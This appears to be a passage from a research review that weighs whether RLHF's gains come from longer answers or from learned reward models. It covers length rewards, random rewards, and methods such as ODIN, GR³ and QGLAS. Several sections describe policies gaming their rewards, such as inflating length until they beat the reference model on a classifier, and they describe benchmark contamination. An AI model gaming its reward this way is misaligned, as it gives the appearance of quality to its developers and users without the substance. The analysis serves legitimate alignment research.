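Only length and non-repetition are strictly surface features. Contriever is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to recognize which passages belong together. The reference answers contain the facts needed to answer closed questions, and Kim and Seo used GPT-4 to identify which questions need them. They didn't collect preference pairs for the reward, but it still relies on knowledge about good answers from Contriever, the reference answers, and GPT-4.

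The question types seem to matter most for the language tasks. When Kim and Seo assigned the types at random, the score on those tasks fell from 34.9 to 28.4, and the AlpacaFarm win rate fell from 37.2% to 34.8%. GPT-4's sorting of the questions is debatable. It classified "How do you heal cuticles?" as closed-ended but a question about deodorizing clothes as open-ended, and Kim and Seo agreed with about 83% of its decisions in a sample of 100.

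On Anthropic-HH, the full formula raised the SFT model's win rate by 7.5 points. The two surface features, length and non-repetition, account for 4.4 of those points, relevance for 2.9, and the closed-ended branch for 0.2. On AlpacaFarm, the surface features account for the whole gain, and the rest of the formula lowers the win rate. These splits are rough because the features multiply one another, so adding them in a different order could change each one's share.

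The gold reward model is a further weakness. StarlingRM-34B was trained on AI feedback, and training a policy on it lengthened answers from 126 to 220 tokens, so it may well favor length. A formula that includes length would then match the gold model's scores partly because both favor longer answers. Shared bias can't be the whole explanation, because the gold score fell when length was the only reward. But Kim and Seo acknowledge that they can't guarantee the gold model tracks true quality. They collected no human ratings of the policies' answers, and GPT-4 both sorted the training questions and judged the results.

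The formula is poor at judging individual answers. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward picks the better of two answers, the full formula was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for UltraRM-13B and 85.1% for StarlingRM-34B. Length alone was right on 77.7% of the ordinary chat pairs but only 32.0% of the hard ones. Yet the formula trained a policy that did about as well on AlpacaFarm as the one trained with UltraRM-13B. During PPO, the reward only has to distinguish between answers that one model gives to the same prompt, and misleading answers like those in RewardBench may be rare among them. Kim and Seo tentatively suggest another cause, that the SFT model is an imperfect reference for computing the KL penalty, and leave the question to future work.

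*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a newer handwritten reward that relies entirely on reference answers. The reward, for general instruction following, is BLEU, an old measure of translation quality. BLEU calculates what share of an answer's words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also appear in a reference answer, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It then cuts the score of answers shorter than the reference, so an answer half as long keeps only 37% of its score. Padding also lowers the score, because words that don't match the reference reduce the shares. BLEU therefore favors answers close to the reference's length, while Kim and Seo's length term favors longer answers without limit.

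Chang and colleagues first tested how often different scores agreed with users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Picking the longer answer agreed with users 65.1% of the time. BLEU with five references reached 74.2%, and two strong reward models with 8 and 27 billion parameters reached 76.7% and 77.6%. (The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger one.) BLEU did worse with poor references. When they came from a model with half a billion parameters, it agreed with users only 60.9% of the time, less often than length did.

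They then trained three models with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks. These are average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT on the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

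Training with BLEU recovered 89% of the gain from training with the reward model on the larger Qwen model and 61% on the smaller one. On Llama, training with either reward did slightly worse than imitating the references. Chang and colleagues' human raters found the BLEU-trained models' answers about as good as those from the models trained with the reward model. Training with a random reward did little or made things worse, so GRPO by itself can't explain the gains on Qwen.

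This is better evidence than Kim and Seo's that a learned preference reward can be replaced, because the comparison uses newer models and includes human raters. It is weaker evidence that the gain comes from surface features, because the training references, half from people and half from language models, contain facts. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, BLEU scores the answer with the right world population higher partly because the figure 6.1 matches the reference.

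A reward based on only a few simple features can end up measuring little except length. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) studied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behavior. Although the title refers to humans, the examples came from GPT-5.1. They trained a simple classifier to tell GPT-5.1's answers from those of the model they wanted to improve, and used its output as the reward. When the classifier was given only an answer's length and its mix of five broad topics, its score had a correlation with length of 0.94 for answers written for adults and 0.92 for answers written for children.

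Wiliński and colleagues used that version as a diagnostic, but they also trained policies on a fuller one that added helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a 27-billion-parameter language model. With this reward held fixed, the answers of a policy that had already been through SFT grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although GPT-5.1's own answers averaged 532. By the end, the classifier nearly always rated the policy's answers as more like GPT-5.1's than GPT-5.1's own. The policy's win rate against the original model fell from 79.0% after SFT alone to 58.1%. Kim and Seo found the same over-optimization with length, but this reward also included quality scores. Retraining the classifier as the policy changed prevented the problem and gave a win rate of 85.8%. Leaving length out of the reward also prevented it and gave 83.7%, even with the reward held fixed.

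### The same style without a reward

If a chatbot's appeal comes largely from longer, better-organized answers, a developer might produce much of that appeal without using a reward. Two papers tried this, one with fine-tuning and one with a prompt.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers by an OpenAI model. They compared this long-answer model with one trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that researchers had selected or written by hand. GPT-4 preferred the long-answer model in 46.3% of comparisons and the LIMA model in 28.3%. Human raters told to ignore length preferred the long-answer model to one trained on all of Alpaca 71% of the time.

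Longer output doesn't fully explain this. The LIMA model's answers were about as long as those of the model trained on long examples. When Zhao and colleagues kept two other competing models from ending their answers before 150 tokens, the judges still preferred the model trained on long examples. During fine-tuning of a later version, answers mostly got shorter while the win rate rose. So choosing examples by length must also select for something else, perhaps detail or structure, and Zhao and colleagues say that length alone is not sufficient.

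Their biggest improvement came from having GPT-3.5-Turbo criticize each of the 1,000 answers and write a better one, with suggestions such as adding detail or bullet points. This raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has a much stronger opponent than the original AlpacaEval, from 3.16% to 6.00%, with slightly shorter answers. Meta's own RLHF version, LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, scored 4.96% after training on about 3 million preference pairs. However, some of those pairs were meant to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

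Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used no fine-tuning in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. Their method, URIAL, prompts a base model, which has had only pretraining, with a general instruction and three sample exchanges, followed by the user's question. The sample answers open by engaging with the question, go through numbered points in detail and close with a short summary. GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities, and ChatGPT rated safety.

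| Model | Helpfulness | Average of six ratings | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, plain sample answers | 3.32 | 3.18 | 87 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.33 | 200 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat (RLHF) | 4.10 | 4.47 | 247 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.74 | 171 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat (RLHF) | 4.50 | 4.67 | 258 |

URIAL matched or beat the RLHF models on helpfulness with shorter answers, which is evidence against the idea that length is what counts. But most of the ratings are close to the maximum of 5, so small differences between good models mean little. Lin and colleagues also found that untuned models were weak at coding and mathematics, and they don't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for RLHF.

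They also compared the models token by token, by having LLaMA-2-7B-Chat write an answer and checking at each position what the base model would have written next. The base model's first choice was the same token 77.7% of the time, and the chat model's token was among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed were often stylistic, such as "However", "Hello" or the start of a refusal. But the base model was always continuing an answer that the chat model had begun, so an early word like "cannot" could change everything after it and still count as only one differing token. Two models with SFT but no RLHF differed from their base models about as rarely, so the pattern isn't specific to RLHF.

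Both papers compare a base model with a finished assistant, so their results don't separate SFT's contribution from RLHF's. Both methods also drew on learned preferences. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was trained with RLHF, to rewrite the answers. Lin and colleagues copied the list format of their sample answers from ChatGPT, and they suspect ChatGPT uses it because a reward model favored it. Once RLHF has found a style that people like, others can apparently copy it easily, but that doesn't show they could have found it without a reward model.

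### Random rewards in mathematics

The most extreme replacement is a reward that carries no information. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with randomly assigned rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 points with rewards based on checking the answers, so random rewards recovered 74% of the gain.

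The result depends heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, and even the Qwen gains largely vanished on a newer test, AIME 2025. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations. The first is that clipping, a part of the training algorithm that limits the size of each update, strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, and this Qwen model tends to reason in a code-like style that suits mathematics. The second is contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen the MATH-500 test, because when given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The third is that strong models in general can improve this way, since some researchers have found gains outside the Qwen family.

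Later experiments also point to what the model can already do. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that when an OLMo-2 model was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens, its final accuracy differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a math problem. The reward carried no information in either case, so the difference must have come from the prompt.

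Shao and colleagues replaced a check for correct answers, not a preference reward, so their result doesn't measure how much of RLHF's helpfulness gain is superficial. But it suggests that a gain after reinforcement learning may owe little to the reward. An experiment that replaces the reward model with a simpler reward can't rule this out without a random-reward run. Singhal and colleagues didn't include one. Chang and colleagues did, and found that random rewards had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

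That gap matters because their length-only policy may have won partly by becoming less random rather than by writing longer answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives this some support, finding that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how random the policy's choices are. Chang and colleagues' control couldn't have detected such a benefit because they always took each model's most probable next token, which removed the randomness from every model they tested. A random-reward run in Singhal and colleagues' set-up, sampled at their fairly high temperature, could show how much of the length-only policy's win rate came from length.

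## The view that reward models add quality beyond length

Replacement ablations can't show how the learned reward produced its gain. Defenders of reward models therefore keep the learned reward, remove the benefit of longer responses, and measure how much of the improvement remains.

Singhal and colleagues tried this on a small scale by balancing the lengths in the Stack data. Later work goes further by removing length from the reward model or changing how reinforcement learning uses its scores.

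### A reward model with two heads

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, made an early and thorough attempt to remove length from the reward model. Where an ordinary reward model has one final layer, or head, ODIN has two on the same internal representation of the answer, one for a quality score r_Q and one for a length score r_L. Training combines three losses:

- The ranking loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the sum r_Q + r_L. It makes the sum predict which answer people preferred.
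- The length loss is |ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L), where L is the length in tokens and ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. It reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one.
- The orthogonality loss is the absolute dot product of the two heads' weights. It pushes the heads to use different parts of the representation.

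The length head captures people's preference for long answers, so the quality head doesn't have to account for it. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the length head and run reinforcement learning on r_Q alone.

In the soft-boiled egg example, the short answer scored 0.5 and the padded one 1.7. Suppose ODIN splits these scores into quality 0.6 and length −0.1 for the short answer, and quality 0.7 and length 1.0 for the padded one. The sums equal the original scores, so they still fit the labelers' choices. Without the length head, the padded answer's lead shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.1, and its predicted chance of winning falls from 77% to 52%.

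Chen and colleagues trained their reward models on about 22,000 examples from OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The table shows how often each model picked the answer that people preferred.

| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred answer is longer | Preferred answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without orthogonality loss | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
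| ODIN | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy dropped by less than one point. The ordinary model's score must therefore have contained a good deal of information besides length.

ODIN's quality head still tends to score longer answers higher. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, while the accuracies in the table imply that the ordinary model picked it about 78% of the time and ODIN about 73%. The quality head can show this tendency even with a correlation near zero, because the length loss compares answers to many different prompts. A score can be uncorrelated with length across prompts and still be higher for the longer of two answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters most in reinforcement learning.

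### Quality against length

Chen and colleagues started from Vicuna-7B, which has had SFT but no RLHF, and ran PPO many times with different learning rates, KL penalties and other settings. They plotted each policy's score against its average answer length and traced the upper edge of the points, which shows the best score reached at each length. A judge that favors long answers raises the scores of longer-winded policies whichever reward model trained them, so it distorts comparisons at the same length much less than comparisons across lengths.

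GPT-4 compared each policy with Vicuna on n = 300 prompts, and the score was 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / n. This score is twice as far from 50 as a win rate that counts ties as half, so a score of 60 corresponds to a win rate of 55%.

ODIN's curve was higher than the ordinary reward model's at every average length from 210 tokens up, and Vicuna's own answers averaged 220. The result also held with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that compares each answer's reward with that of the policy's most probable answer. If anything, the search favored the ordinary reward model, because Chen and colleagues gave it more runs and added length penalties and a cap on the reward.

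Eight college students also compared answers from policies matched at roughly 220, 238 and 265 tokens. At all three lengths, they preferred the ODIN policy to one trained with the ordinary reward model and a length penalty, and the margin was wider at the longer lengths. Each comparison used only 60 prompts. In one example, a user asked what the LaTeX command \multirow{5}{*} does. The ODIN policy explained in 96 tokens that it makes a table cell spanning several lines. The other policy used 285 tokens and wrongly described it as a way to center a row of five items.

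A reward that only counts tokens couldn't produce a difference between policies at the same length, so the learned reward must have contributed something else. Tests that don't use a judge give less evidence of improvement over the SFT model, Vicuna. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions with multiple-choice questions, so a longer answer can't earn points. An ODIN policy with 230-token answers scored 34.6% on it, compared with 33.9% for a policy trained with the ordinary reward model at that length and 32.7% for Vicuna. But on three other benchmarks, covering reasoning, reading and general knowledge, every policy scored within a point of Vicuna.

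### Higher scores at the starting length

GR³ (group relative reward rescaling), the modified GRPO from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, leaves the reward model alone and shrinks the reward of longer answers:

R̂ = R / (1 + α · ℓ/ℓ̄)

R is the original reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, ℓ is the answer's length, and ℓ̄ is the average length of the answers sampled for the same prompt. The coefficient α sets how strongly length affects the reward. Many earlier methods subtract a length penalty instead, so a policy can offset a bad answer's low reward by keeping the answer very short. Under GR³, a bad answer has a reward near zero, so shortening it gains almost nothing.

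In the chat experiments α was only 0.00133, so an answer of average length keeps 99.87% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 99.73%. This small difference can still affect training because GRPO divides the differences within a group by their standard deviation. When all eight sampled answers score close to 1, a difference in the third decimal place can determine which of them become more likely. Such a small penalty prevented most of the growth in length, which suggests that the extra tokens were adding very little reward by then.

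The next table gives scores on two chat benchmarks. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates, which estimate how often a model would win if both models' answers were equally long. The Arena-Hard-Auto scores are not corrected for length.

| Policy | Arena-Hard-Auto | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
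| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

On the 8B model, plain GRPO gained 13.4 points on Arena-Hard-Auto while doubling response length. GR³ gained 15.6 points while adding seven tokens. This is probably the clearest result in favor of reward models. The models ran without hidden reasoning, so the token counts describe the text the judge saw. They also always output the most probable next token, so the gain can't come from a trained policy making fewer random mistakes. Fewer random mistakes could explain part of Singhal and colleagues' length-only result.

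On the 4B model, answers grew by 21% with GR³, so length may have helped a little. Scores that aren't corrected for length can mislead. Plain GRPO gained 19.2 points on Arena-Hard-Auto but lost 6.2 on length-controlled AlpacaEval. GR³ improved on both, but its AlpacaEval gains were only 4.0 and 5.6 points. The two benchmarks use different prompts and opponents, so the gap between their gains doesn't measure the effect of length.

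An unchanged average length can also hide changes on individual prompts, since a policy may write less where length doesn't improve the judge's score and more where it does. A policy can add headings or bold type, or adopt a more confident tone, without using many more tokens. GR³'s result on the 8B model therefore largely rules out length as the explanation, but not other surface features.

### Quality first, then brevity

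Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, argue that methods like GR³ can discard good answers by accident. GRPO raises or lowers an answer's probability according to its advantage, which depends on how far its reward is above or below the average for the same prompt. Adjusting the rewards for length also moves the average, so an answer slightly above it can end up below. When they applied GR³ at a strength of α = 0.3 to stored answers, the sign of the advantage flipped for 5% of those scored by a learned reward model and 19% of those scored by a language model with a rubric.

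Their method, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), computes every advantage from quality alone. It then adds a bonus to answers that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average of the positive ones:

new advantage = A + λ · h

Here h grows as the answer gets shorter than the reference, reaching 1 at half the reference length or less. The scale λ is s · (0.6 − 0.3 · s₊/s), where s is the gap between the group's highest reward and its 25th percentile, and s₊ is the spread of rewards among the positive answers. The bonus is therefore larger when the positive answers have similar rewards, but it never changes the sign of an advantage.

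Suppose five sampled answers have rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, with an average of 0.6. The best answer has 600 tokens and an advantage of 0.3, and the runner-up has 400 tokens and an advantage of 0.2. The other three get no bonus however short they are. The reference length is 500 tokens, so the runner-up is 20% shorter and h is 0.4. With s = 0.5 and s₊ = 0.1, λ is 0.27 and the bonus is 0.108, which raises the runner-up's advantage to 0.308, just above the longer answer's 0.3. If the runner-up's reward had been 0.7, the longer answer would have stayed well ahead.

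Weng and colleagues compared QGLAS with quality-only training, GR³, and group relative length control (GRLC). NVIDIA developed GRLC for its Nemotron 3 Nano model, whose responses grew during RLHF mostly because the hidden reasoning got longer. GRLC adds a reward for being shorter than other responses to the same prompt, measuring the reasoning and the final answer separately. It also gives a bonus to the response with the shortest reasoning and to the one with the shortest final answer, if that response's quality is in roughly the top fifth of the group.

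They measured the result with quality-gain retention, which has the same form as the share recovered in a replacement ablation:

retention = (S_method − S_start) / (S_quality-only − S_start)

S is the average score on three benchmarks. One of them, IFBench, uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions. The other two are the Hard Prompts and Creative Writing parts of Arena-Hard-v2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The gains are measured from models that had already been through post-training.

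| Policy | IFBench | Hard Prompts | Creative Writing | Average | Tokens | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, start | 29.22 | 15.63 | 16.53 | 20.46 | 3,792 | 0% |
| Quality-only | 26.89 | 21.03 | 48.20 | 32.04 | 4,207 | 100% |
| GR³ | 25.07 | 17.07 | 45.47 | 29.20 | 2,824 | 75.5% |
| GRLC | 24.78 | 20.13 | 42.50 | 29.14 | 2,877 | 74.9% |
| QGLAS | 25.96 | 20.40 | 50.47 | 32.28 | 2,845 | 102.0% |
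| GLM-4.7-Flash, start | 53.00 | 28.33 | 47.53 | 42.95 | 6,571 | 0% |
| Quality-only | 40.11 | 60.23 | 80.57 | 60.30 | 7,199 | 100% |
| GR³ | 36.56 | 50.03 | 78.83 | 55.14 | 4,780 | 70.2% |
| GRLC | 37.33 | 49.17 | 77.90 | 54.80 | 4,935 | 68.3% |
| QGLAS | 39.00 | 59.30 | 81.80 | 60.03 | 4,904 | 98.4% |

On Qwen3-4B, quality-only training gained 11.58 points and QGLAS gained 11.82, or 102% as much. The extra 2% is too small to matter, since QGLAS led by only 0.1 to 0.3 points in each of three repeated runs. But QGLAS used 32% fewer tokens than quality-only training and 25% fewer than the starting model, so greater total length can't explain its higher score over the starting model. GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model, shows nearly the same pattern.

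### What the judge saw

Total token count may be the wrong measure of length, because it includes the hidden reasoning these models produce before they answer, and the judge presumably saw only the final answers. If a model cut its reasoning from 1,400 tokens to 700 and lengthened its story from 600 to 1,000, the total would fall by 15%, but the judge would see a story two-thirds longer.

Weng and colleagues don't report the length of the final answers separately, but one of their checks offers a clue. Arena-Hard-v2 has a built-in length control, which estimates how much relative length affects the judge's choices and removes that effect from the scores. If the judge favors long answers, the correction lowers the scores of models that write them. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

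| Policy | Hard Prompts | With length control | Creative Writing | With length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15.63 | 15.03 | 16.53 | 18.93 |
| Quality-only | 21.03 | 16.60 | 48.20 | 46.20 |
| QGLAS | 20.40 | 17.30 | 50.47 | 48.33 |

On Creative Writing, the length correction raised the starting model's score by 2.4 points and lowered QGLAS's by 2.1. This would be odd if the correction used total tokens, because the starting model used more of them (2,004 against 1,723). Most likely, the correction used the length of the final answers, and QGLAS's were longer. The trained model may reason less and write more, so the drop in total tokens is weaker evidence than it looks.

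The length-corrected scores are better evidence. The correction lowers QGLAS's gain on Creative Writing only from 33.9 points to 29.4, but on Hard Prompts it lowers QGLAS's gain from 4.8 to 2.3 and that of quality-only training from 5.4 to 1.6. The corrected Hard Prompts scores have margins of error of more than a point, so little of the quality-only gain may remain. Length could therefore explain most of what ordinary, quality-only training added to this model on difficult requests, much as Singhal and colleagues would predict. GLM-4.7-Flash gained about 31 points on Hard Prompts, but the length-controlled results don't cover it.

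### Better stories, worse compliance

On Qwen3-4B, almost all of QGLAS's average gain comes from Creative Writing, where it gained 33.9 points. It gained 4.8 points on Hard Prompts and lost 3.3 on IFBench. A story has no correct answer, so the Creative Writing score depends entirely on GPT-4.1's judgment. Weng and colleagues repeated the judging with a large Qwen model and got the same ranking of the four trained policies. They didn't include the starting model in that check, so the size of the improvement over it still depends on GPT-4.1.

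Scores fell on IFBench, the only one of the three benchmarks that doesn't rely on a judge. Quality-only training lowered Qwen3-4B from 29.22 to 26.89 and GLM-4.7-Flash from 53.00 to 40.11, a drop of about a quarter for GLM. QGLAS lowered each score by about another point. For users who give a chatbot exact instructions, this is a loss of helpfulness, but gains in creative writing mask it in the average.

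The losses seem to come from this particular reward model. Weng and colleagues also ran quality-only training on Qwen3-4B with rewards from a language model, which either checked answers against a rubric or gave each an overall score.

| Reward | IFBench | Hard Prompts | Creative Writing | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 29.22 | 15.63 | 16.53 | 3,792 |
| Learned reward model | 26.89 | 21.03 | 48.20 | 4,207 |
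| Rubric | 33.11 | 19.07 | 28.87 | 4,125 |
| Overall score | 32.88 | 17.13 | 23.50 | 4,248 |

The three trained policies used almost the same number of tokens, but their Creative Writing scores range from 23.50 to 48.20, so it's hard to see how total length could explain the difference. The learned reward model clearly changed the policy in a way that the other rewards didn't. It's less clear that this change improved quality, because GPT-4.1 rated the results very highly but the policy followed instructions less well.

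### Why a low retention proves little

GR³ and GRLC lost a quarter to a third of the gain, while QGLAS reached about the same total length with almost no loss. The loss must therefore come largely from how GR³ and GRLC hold length down, rather than from the gain's dependence on length. Weng and colleagues tested this by correcting only the answers whose advantage GR³ had flipped. Retention on Qwen3-4B rose from 75.5% to between 80% and 87%, with little change in length.

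Retention also depends on how much a method shortens the answers. On Qwen3-4B, QGLAS retained 111% of the gain at its mildest setting, which cut length by 14%, and 74% at its harshest, which cut length by 46%. GR³ retained 94% when it cut length by 17%. To cut length by a third, Weng and colleagues had to set GR³'s α to 0.3, more than 200 times the value in the original chat experiments, so the 75.5% retention isn't a fair measure of GR³ as its inventors used it.

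High retention is therefore more informative than low retention. If even one policy keeps the whole gain at a shorter length, the gain didn't depend on the extra length. A policy that loses a third of the gain may have lost it because of poor training.

### Better reward models and shorter answers

If reward models contribute more than a preference for length, a more accurate one should produce a better policy without longer answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tested this with generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before choosing one. They trained one version only to pick the answer that people preferred. Another also earned reward when its critique matched the main points of a critique written by a person, which made it harder to succeed by guessing. The second version was right 63.4% of the time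 across seven test sets and the first 61.6%. (The paper prints 64.8% for the second, but that isn't the average of the seven scores it lists.)

Wang and colleagues then used each version to train the same 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps. Averaged over four LLM judges, the policy trained with the critique-based version won 52.3% of comparisons on Arena-Hard-v2, lost 39.4% and tied the rest. A two-point difference in accuracy led to a clear difference between the policies, although the lead ranged from about 5 points with one judge to 23 with another. The winning policy's responses were also shorter during training, but it is a reasoning model, so this may again reflect less hidden reasoning.

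The critique-based reward model also did well on tasks with checkable answers. When it picked the best of eight samples from the untrained model, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 67.6% on MATH-500 and from 77.1% to 86.0% on HumanEval+, a programming test. The version without critiques raised the mathematics score to 66.0% but lowered the programming score to 75.0%. Extra words don't make a wrong solution pass such tests, so the better reward model must have had some ability to recognize correct work. However, the results don't include a comparison with picking the longest or shortest sample, and on reasoning problems length itself could be a clue to which solution is right.

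### The missing length-only run

None of these experiments includes a policy trained on length alone, so the 2023 finding that a length-only reward can match a learned one remains untested in the set-ups that produced the best evidence for reward models. Chang and colleagues came close when they compared a reward model with BLEU and a random reward, but BLEU measures much more than length.

Researchers could test whether length alone accounts for the gain by repeating the GR³ experiment with Singhal and colleagues' length formula as the reward. They would train Qwen3-8B on the same prompts, with the target set near 2,343 tokens, the length plain GRPO reached. If Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 77.2 to about 90, extra length would be enough to match plain GRPO's gain on a modern model, even though GR³ shows that it isn't necessary. If the score barely moved, the 2023 result would look specific to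 small models whose short answers left a lot out. A second run with the target at 1,171 tokens, the starting length, would show how much the score changes when training rewards neither better nor longer answers. Neither run needs a reward model, so both would be cheaper than the published experiments.

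## The view that length is part of helpfulness

On a fourth view, when a longer answer helps by including more information, the extra length is one of the ways RLHF improves a model. It is then a mistake to treat a gain from length as a lesser kind of gain, as researchers do both in the length-only experiments and in the attempts to remove length. Even Singhal and colleagues grant that length may be a legitimate thing to optimize. If so, the share of the gain that comes from length depends on which answers one compares, and a large share isn't necessarily bad.

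### Confounder or mediator

Suppose someone asks how to clean mold off bathroom tiles with bleach. The SFT model says to dilute the bleach, spray it on, wait ten minutes and rinse. After RLHF, one policy adds a needed warning never to mix bleach with ammonia or vinegar, because the fumes are toxic. Another policy adds a sentence of the same length that repeats the instructions. Suppose a judge prefers both answers to the original.

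In causal analysis, a confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect.

Adding a useful warning makes an answer both longer and more helpful, so the longer answer would win even with a judge who didn't care about length. The warning is therefore a confounder when testing whether length by itself makes a judge prefer an answer. Repetition makes an answer longer without making it more useful, so if the repetitive answer wins, the extra words themselves must be the reason.

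RLHF lengthens a model's answers, and judges prefer the longer answers, so length is a mediator of RLHF's effect on judges' preferences. Adjusting for length therefore removes part of a real effect, unlike adjusting for a confounder, which removes a spurious one. Whether that is desirable depends on what the extra words contain.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the length-controlled win rate, calls length an "undesirable" mediator. Length is a mediator because training changes it. Calling it undesirable is a judgment, which fits the repeated instructions much better than the warning.

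### Total and direct effects

Let W(c, l) be the win rate of answers with content c and length l, where content means everything about the answers except their length. Training changes both, so there are two effects to measure:

total effect = W(new, long) − W(old, short)

direct effect at length l = W(new, l) − W(old, l)

The right measure of the gain depends on the question. A developer who wants to know whether users will prefer the new model's answers as it writes them needs the total effect. The direct effect is useful to a researcher studying whether the new model would still be preferred if both models had to write answers of the same length.

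The following win rates, all invented, show what happens when someone tries to divide the total effect between length and content:

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old content | 50% | 54% |
| New content | 53% | 63% |

Training raises the model's win rate from 50% to 63%, a gain of 13 points. If length is added before the new content, it raises the win rate from 50% to 54% and accounts for 4 of the 13 points, or 31%. If length is added after the new content, it raises the win rate from 53% to 63% and accounts for 10 points, or 77%. Both calculations are correct. Length alone adds 4 points, new content alone adds 3, and the other 6 appear only when the two are combined, perhaps because extra length helps most when the model has new content to add. Splitting those 6 points evenly would give length a 54% share, but the even split is only a convention.

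The experiments in the previous sections correspond to different cells of this table. Training on a length-only reward is meant to produce long answers with the old content, which in this example would recover 31% of the gain. Training on a reward without length is meant to produce short answers with the new content. That would keep 23% of the gain, so length would appear to account for the other 77%. Two research groups studying the same model could therefore disagree, with one reporting that length explains less than a third of the gain and the other that it explains more than three quarters.

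The gains from the two changes can also overlap. If old content in long answers won 58%, new content in short answers 58%, and new content in long answers 60%, then either change alone would recover 80% of the gain. Such overlap could reconcile two results that seem to conflict. Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward did about as well as the learned one, while GR³ kept the whole gain on Qwen3-8B with almost no extra length. This is only a possibility, since the two experiments used different models and neither tested all four combinations of content and length.

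A real comparison shows how much the choice of measure matters. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO training. GPT-4 Turbo judged each answer against its own ordinary answer to the same question in one test, and against one of its answers from the same 200-word length band in the other. The last two columns show how much of the gain remained with length matching, calculated first in percentage points and then in Bradley-Terry scores, log(W/(1 − W)), where W is the win rate.

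| Model | Gain, ordinary opponent | Gain, matched opponent | Remaining, in points | Remaining, in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.73 | 3.20 | 68% | 53% |
| 13B | 6.47 | 5.10 | 79% | 56% |
| 70B | 8.33 | 6.96 | 84% | 67% |

The two percentages differ because the win rates are low, between 4% and 18%. Going from 4% to 8% takes a much larger improvement in score than going from 14% to 18%. A researcher therefore has to choose a scale as well as a comparison, and for the 13B model the choice of scale changes the remaining share from about four fifths to a little over half.

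The matched test only approximates the direct effect. DPO lengthened the answers by about 80 words, and many answers could grow that much without leaving their length band, so some of the remaining gain may come from length. Answers that moved up a band were judged against a different opponent than before.

A percentage for length therefore means little until its author says which answers were compared, at what length, and on what scale.

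### When longer answers say more

Hu and colleagues think length matters mainly because longer answers usually contain more information. They split the quality of an answer into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers correctness, consistency, lack of toxicity and anything else that doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer given the question, measured by conditional entropy. Entropy doesn't capture whether the information is true or wanted, so a paragraph on the history of bleach would add information mass to an answer about cleaning a bathroom without making it more useful.

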